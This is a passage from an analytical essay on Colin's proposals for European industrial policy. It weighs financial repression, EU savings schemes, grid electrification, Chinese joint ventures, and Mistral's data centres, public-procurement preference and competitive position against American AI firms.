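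Even this success may not justify compulsion. If the saver could have earned the same 7% on American shares, Europe would be no richer for keeping the money at home, and the saver would be €51 poorer. The policy is worthwhile only if the investment also brings Europe wages, taxes or know-how that it would otherwise have missed, worth more than any extra return available abroad.

The loss would fall mostly on people who keep their savings in the bank. Rich families own companies and property, whose prices tend to rise with inflation, so financial repression could spare much of the wealth whose concentration Colin regrets. Other savers would try to buy property too. Colin told Kofinas that the 1970s were a good time to borrow because inflation in effect paid people to invest in an apartment or a business. Without some curb on property, low interest and high inflation could therefore push money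 into the very asset he wants it to leave. His 2019 programme included such a curb, the "ruthless" regulation of urban land, inspired by the economist Henry George, who wanted to tax away landowners' unearned gains. By 2025 Colin had replaced it with self-employment as the modern version of land reform.

In the interview, Colin also presented financial repression more as a forecast than a recommendation. He expects heavily indebted Western governments to reduce their debts through inflation, financial repression and higher productivity, and to force savers into domestic assets. That could leave less money for the companies he wants to help, since a pension fund can't invest in startups the money it has to lend to the state.

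Compulsion also looks out of proportion to the shortage of growth capital. The annual gap between European and American late-stage investment is €70bn, or 0.7% of the about €10 trillion that Europeans keep in bank deposits. Colin's plan makes more sense for power grids and other infrastructure, which need far more money.

### Brussels prefers to persuade

The European Commission wants to move the same savings by making investment more attractive. Its savings and investments union, a strategy from March 2025, includes investment accounts with tax advantages and extra pensions that enrol workers automatically, according to *What is the savings and investments union?* (2026), an explainer on the political website radical centre. Spain created its own account by decree in October 2026. Financial repression would make savers accept lower returns, whereas the Commission argues that they can earn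 more in capital markets than in the bank, as *From deposits to investment* (2026) from the Florence School of Banking and Finance explains.

The Martens Centre, a centre-right think tank, supports the plan but says that national opposition is already delaying it and that the plan ignores how deeply averse continental households are to risk. People who resist a voluntary account with a tax break would probably not welcome a compulsory one that loses value. Automatic enrolment is a promising compromise, because savers can leave but many never do.

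The EU is also putting public money into growth capital. The first European Tech Champions Initiative, a €3.9bn fund that invests in other funds, backed 15 funds with target sizes of at least €1bn. Its successor is supposed to reach €15bn and mobilise €80bn in all, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026). By November 2026, seven governments, not including France, had committed only about €2bn, and 14 institutions had declared an intention to channel more than €8bn into growing companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026).

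A separate €5bn Scaleup Europe Fund made its first investment in August, in the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. ICEYE's valuation had already risen from €2.4bn to more than €10bn in six months (Staunstrup, 2026, *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*). The company sells to governments in several countries and would probably pass Colin's export test, but a company whose valuation is rising that fast can raise money almost anywhere. The Commission chose EQT, a Swedish investment firm that the Wallenbergs' holding company helped to found in 1994, to run the fund. Some of Europe's new growth capital will therefore pass through a firm with roots in the kind of family network that Colin blames for the shortage.

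Colin's job at Vsquared is hard to reconcile with his advice. The firm invests in deep tech, which Kühn and colleagues define as breakthroughs, while Colin tells Europe to prefer frugal mastery of technology to chasing breakthroughs at any price. The two are compatible if private funds risk their clients' money on breakthroughs and governments steer ordinary people's savings towards proven technology. But Europe's deep-tech funds already rely heavily on public money, and the European Investment Fund backs more of the specialised ones than any other investor. If governments followed Colin's advice strictly, funds like Vsquared could lose some of that support.

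## What would he have the state build and buy, and does Mistral fit?

Colin is clearest about what Europe should build when he talks about electricity. On Hidden Forces he said that the hard work of the day was electrifying the entire economy, not building new AI models. He expects Americans to neglect this work because they can make money more easily from oil, gas and finance. He wants Europe to follow China, which has already started.

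### The programmable grid

Electricity grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment. They can turn a few large power stations up or down, but solar panels and wind turbines are harder to manage because there are so many of them and their output depends on the weather. Colin puts his hopes in the programmable grid, a network of many dispersed sources that software continuously balances, for instance by filling batteries at noon and delaying car charging until the wind picks up. He expects entrepreneurs to build things on it that nobody can foresee yet.

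He calls this a hunch. It came to him during a week in New York in May 2025, when he read a venture capitalist's article about energy startups and a Financial Times article about China as an "electrostate", and met Arthur Kroeber, a China analyst at the research firm Gavekal. Kroeber told him that the most important thing happening in the world was that China had just overtaken France in electricity's share of final energy use. Final use is the energy that households, vehicles and companies consume directly, which excludes the fuel that power stations burn.

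The claim about China and France is probably right. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts China's share at about 30%, level with Japan and above the United States and the EU. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, put the French share at about a quarter in its 2021 study of the country's energy future. But Colin was wrong to say that France used to be the most electrified country in the developed world, since Norway gets about half of its final energy from electricity. And a high share is a poor sign of technological leadership. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Bangladesh has also overtaken the United States and Europe, yet Bangladesh makes few of the machines involved.

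The share also doesn't measure software. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, is taking its grid software to China through a joint venture. Dialogue Earth's *Can a UK-China power trading venture assist China's energy transition?* cites an expert named Gao, who says China's electricity markets disclose too little data. Chinese companies also find it hard to use "virtual power plants", which are groups of small batteries and appliances that an operator runs as one power station. Profits are therefore low, and companies have little reason to improve their software. China is far ahead in making panels and batteries, but it could learn from at least one European company's grid software.

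### France's nuclear programme

Colin's precedent is the nuclear programme that France expanded in the 1970s, as oil shocks hit other economies. He recalls that, besides building reactors, the government had to push people to electrify everything they could, because cheap nuclear power was of little use to a household that heated with oil.

The programme supports his argument even better than he suggests, because it was catch-up development in a rich European country, without the low wages of 1970s Korea. In 1969 France gave up on its own reactor design and chose an American one, which the French company Framatome built under licence from Westinghouse. French engineers then mastered the design and built dozens of reactors.

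But France then had a state monopoly, EDF, that built the power stations, ran the grid and sold the electricity. A programmable grid depends on millions of people choosing to buy an electric car or replace a gas boiler, and many will not do so while electricity is expensive. Colin does not explain how he would make it cheaper.

### Would Chinese companies teach Europeans?

In support of joint ventures with Chinese companies, Colin mentions Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*, which describes how Apple trained a large part of Chinese manufacturing. According to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, European officials are considering a similar approach, which would allow foreign investment in strategic sectors only through joint ventures with majority European ownership, local management and shared technology.

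Colin himself has doubts. People who know China tell him that Europeans would never work as hard to learn from the Chinese as the Chinese worked to learn from them. Few Europeans speak Chinese, life in Europe is comfortable, and Europeans find it humiliating to be the pupils after once ruling much of the world. He hopes that France at least has some affinity with China. Both countries select their officials by competitive examination, and people in both expect the government to solve problems and like to do business over a good meal.

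It is less clear that Chinese companies want to teach. Xu reports in *Europe's bet on Chinese EV joint ventures may be solving yesterday's problem* that Soh Weiming, a car industry veteran, expects Chinese carmakers to build factories across Europe and keep their secrets. China's own experience with gas turbines was mixed. Foreign manufacturers shared mature designs in return for market access, and their Chinese partners learned to make the turbines. But by the late 2000s the partners still lacked the materials science and aerodynamics to design their own, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond "Forced Transfer"*. Colin could accept that result for a while, since he wants Europe to master production first. But if Chinese engineers kept the battery recipes to themselves, European workers would learn little more than assembly.

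The main objection to all this is dependence. China's state-owned grid company has tried to buy into seven European grid operators and succeeded with four, according to EDHEC's *China's bid for control of Europe's power grid*. It owns 25% of Portugal's operator, REN. *China's view of Europe's energy system* (2026), from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, warns that this stake gives the Chinese company a say in REN's strategy just as Europe prepares to invest billions in its grids.

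Depending on imported gas is worse than depending on imported solar panels, because gas has to be delivered every day, while a panel keeps working for decades even if its buyer and seller fall out. Devices that connect to the internet carry a greater risk, since whoever updates their software may be able to switch them off, and this matters more as the grid becomes more programmable. Europe could reduce the risk by buying Chinese panels and batteries but having European companies write and control the software, which at least Octopus knows how to do.

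### Data centres want the same electricity

Colin does not mention data centres, public purchasing of AI or the French AI company Mistral in the February 2025 essay or the interview. The rest of this section applies his argument to them, and he might apply it differently.

Mistral is the obvious test case, because its main competitors are all American or Chinese. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 after working for large American companies. Mensch, the chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12bn, and was aiming for €1bn in revenue by the end of the year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). It was also spending €1bn on research and development in 2026.

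Mistral used to rely on cloud companies for most of its computing, but it is now building its own data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed €830m for one near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*.

| Project | Size | Timing or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Les Ulis, near Paris | 10 MW | Planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
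| Sweden | 25 MW | €1.2bn |
| Another site in France | 80 MW | Planned for 2027 |
| Total capacity Mistral wants | 1,000 MW (1 GW) | By 2029 |

Mensch estimates that 1 GW costs $50bn over five years, more than three times what his company is worth. It should bring in about $20bn a year, twice its annual cost. According to a deputy at the hearing, Mistral also has a very small stake in Campus IA, a much larger project southeast of Paris to which an Abu Dhabi fund has committed €35bn. The deputy expects the site to use 1.4 to 1.6 GW.

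France has nearly 9 GW of power to spare on average, so Campus IA alone would take about a sixth of the surplus. Mensch fears that American companies will claim most of the rest within two years, because they can afford to build before they have customers. But the surplus exists partly because so many French cars, boilers and factories still run on oil and gas. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses about as much electricity as three and a half million electric cars. If Colin's priority is electrifying the economy, a government following him has to ask what other uses of electricity each new data centre would displace.

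Mensch wants far more of them. He told deputies that Europe would need 400 GW within about five years, which is more than the EU's average electricity consumption today. His other figures imply a much smaller number. He expects Europeans to spend a tenth of their payroll on AI, about €1 trillion a year. If 1 GW brings in about 20 billion a year, 50 GW would be enough. That is still about a sixth of the EU's current consumption. Social Europe's *Europe's AI revolution runs on public infrastructure* notes that getting a grid connection already takes years in parts of Europe.

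The EU nevertheless invited bids in July 2026 for up to seven more "AI gigafactories", with up to €10bn of public money. Mensch says that electricity makes up only about 10% of the cost of AI output, so a country that supplies only the power will see 90% of the spending go elsewhere. This is a good argument for having European companies run the data centres. The 10% figure also means that cheap nuclear power gives France only a small advantage, since halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by about 5%.

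### ASML and the industrial customers

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, invested €1.3bn in Mistral for about 11% of the shares. ASML said it wanted to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations so that customers would get better machines sooner. Many commentators saw the investment as a political gesture in favour of European technology.

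This comes close to the specialised supplier that Colin expects most AI companies to become. Toyota has long owned part of Denso, its largest parts supplier. ASML was itself the supplier in such a deal in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares to help pay for its next generation of machines. ASML is also an awkward example for Colin. He writes that specialised suppliers will not become technology giants, yet ASML is a specialised supplier and one of the most valuable companies in Europe.

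Mistral has since added to its industrial business. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) announces engineering tools for design, simulation and production, with Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners. The company also installs its software on customers' own machines for a licence fee and publishes open weights, so an engineer at a carmaker can adapt a model without sending company data abroad. Mensch says that customers form longer partnerships with suppliers in Europe than in America, and that American rivals find these partnerships hard to copy. All of this suits a strategy of mastering technology by using it in factories.

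Mistral's export share looks good or mediocre depending on whether sales to the rest of Europe count as exports. About 30% of its revenue comes from France, 45% from the rest of Europe and 25% from elsewhere, so exports are about 70% of revenue for France but only about 25% for Europe as a whole. Even the lower figure is respectable for a three-year-old company. In August 2026, Mistral announced a deal with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

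Mensch regards the lack of common labour and tax law as the heaviest burden on Mistral, whereas Colin claims that language and culture divide Europe more than law does. Mensch had to set up legal entities in about ten countries, sign hundreds of documents and open dozens of bank accounts, though he also complains about having to sell in some twenty languages. He partly supports Colin on the strictness of the rules. Mistral needs only five people for compliance, which he finds tiresome but affordable, although he thinks the rules frighten off new founders.

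Mistral departs from Colin's model by training its own large models. A supplier could instead take an open Chinese model, adapt it for aircraft design and spend its money on engineers who understand aircraft. Mensch argues that a company has to train large models to know what is in them and to control them. That may be true for an army, but it is less obvious for a furniture company that wants to forecast demand.

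### What a European preference costs

Mensch also wants governments to buy European. In April 2026 he said that public purchasing could decide whether European technology survives, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *Public procurement critical for the 'survival' of European tech, Mistral CEO says*, reported. In its 2026 playbook, Mistral AI proposes a preference for European companies in strategic sectors, including AI, chips and energy. A bidder would have to meet three conditions:

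1. It has its corporate seat in the EU.
2. Europeans control it, and no outsider has decisive influence.
3. A substantial part of its staff, research or production is in the EU.

Mistral would probably qualify, since American venture capital funds own less than 30% of it. Public bodies could still buy from outsiders if no suitable European product existed, if the need were urgent or if their systems required it. The effect of the preference depends mostly on how "suitable" is defined. If a product only has to work, officials will have to buy European models that are clearly worse than American ones, but if it has to be nearly as good as the best, the preference may rarely apply to AI models.

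Governments can give domestic companies a preference by reserving contracts for them, or by treating foreign bids as if they were more expensive, as the United States has done under the Buy American Act since 1933. Suppose a ministry wants an AI assistant for 10,000 officials. An American company offers it for €10m a year and a European one for €11.5m. If the ministry adds 20% to the American price when it compares the bids, the European company wins and taxpayers pay €1.5m a year more. If it excludes the American company, the European one has less reason to keep its price down.

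A difference in quality can cost more than that. If the American assistant saved each official five more minutes a day, choosing the European one would lose the ministry about 180,000 hours of work a year, worth more than €7m at €40 an hour. CERRE's *The Role of European Preference in Europe's Economic Strategy* (2026) similarly warns of reduced competition and higher prices, but accepts that a well-designed preference could serve public goals. Several EU laws in preparation, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, are likely to make member states adopt a European preference for the first time.

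Mensch's best argument for it is that if Mistral knows governments will buy its services for years, it can borrow against those contracts and build data centres before its rivals take the electricity. But public buyers provide only about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of that from France, and he told the Assemblée nationale that he was not trying to raise the share much. Mistral's survival hardly seems to depend on it. One public client is the Caisse des Dépôts, France's state-owned long-term investor, with which Mistral brings AI to local public services. Smaller companies have more to complain about, since startups receive only 1.4% of the French state's purchases, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

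Cédric O, a former digital minister who co-founded Mistral and owns shares in it, also wants to reserve some public contracts for European companies. But in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he gives priority to investment capital, because he believes a European company with guaranteed public customers would still turn to American or Middle Eastern investors once it needed billions. Like Colin, he regrets that Europeans keep so much of their savings in property. He would rather the state back many companies and see which survive than choose among them itself.

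Colin's views support arguments both for and against favoring European suppliers such as Mistral. In the February 2025 essay, he advises Europe against copying American protectionism in retaliation. A preference that shelters Mistral from competition at home would also weaken the export discipline he admires. But in the same essay he accuses American technology companies of a new corporate imperialism, worse than the East India Company's, and cites Elon Musk's interference in German and British politics. That belief would be a political reason to pay more for a European supplier.

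### Does a second-best model earn anything?

A month after Mensch warned deputies that a foreign supplier could cut Europe off, the Trump administration barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's model Fable. A few days later, Garicano and Grimm (2026) argued against a European alternative in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. Based on early reports, they think Washington wanted to shut the model down for everyone and used export controls because that was easiest. They expect future restrictions to be more narrowly targeted. In their view, Europeans will be safer as customers so large that American companies will lobby to keep them, as Nvidia lobbies to be allowed to sell chips to China.

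Their main argument is that in law, finance or any other competitive field, a slightly better model can bring a much larger reward, so customers want the best and the second-best earns almost nothing. The revenue Mistral had reported earlier in the year was less than 1% of Anthropic's. Meta was planning to spend $125bn on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and was still failing to catch up. A Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google began in 2005 and was over by 2013.

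This is a serious objection to Mistral's largest models, but a less serious one to its industrial business. ASML needs a supplier that understands its machines and protects its data, and it may accept a somewhat weaker model in return. Mensch also disputes how far behind Mistral is. He claims its models can find all the security flaws that made Anthropic's Mythos famous, although it is easier to find a flaw once somebody has shown it exists. Garicano and Grimm concede that if progress slowed, European companies could catch up.

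They also cite South Korea, but to make the opposite case from Colin's. They argue that countries grow rich by importing foreign technology, and that Brazil, Argentina and Mexico lost decades trying to replace imports. Korea's carmakers did learn from abroad, but the country also all but closed its car market to imports until the late 1980s. Korean buyers paid for that protection, while the need to export kept Hyundai from relying on them alone. A European preference without an export test would copy the protection and its cost to buyers, but not the pressure to compete abroad.

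Mensch is right that a foreign supplier can cut off a service overnight, and Garicano and Grimm are too relaxed about this risk when they compare AI to Gmail and Google Maps. But a hospital can protect itself with any open model it has already downloaded, including a Chinese one. Buying from Mistral would still leave Europe dependent on American chips. Mensch admits that Europe cannot compete without foreign suppliers, and wants Europe to export enough technology to have some bargaining power.

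Garicano and Grimm interviewed several European data-centre companies, and all said nobody would build at scale without subsidies. The companies partly blamed high power prices. That can be true even if Mensch's figure of 10% is right, because many operators provide only the building and the power while their tenants buy the chips, so electricity is a much larger share of the operators' costs. Garicano and Grimm would rather have Germany restart its nuclear reactors than have Brussels subsidise computing. Cheaper power would also help the electrification Colin wants, whatever happens to AI.

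Public purchasing can work without sheltering one company. Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* gives the example of Ukraine, which had seven drone manufacturers before the full-scale invasion of 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. The defence ministry promised to buy in large quantities, and 96% of the small piloted attack drones it bought came from Ukrainian companies, which had to compete with one another. Europe has far fewer than 500 companies that train large AI models, so a preference for European models would mostly favour Mistral. Many more European companies could build software for hospitals, tax offices or power grids on top of whichever model works best, and governments could buy from them without knowing in advance which would succeed.
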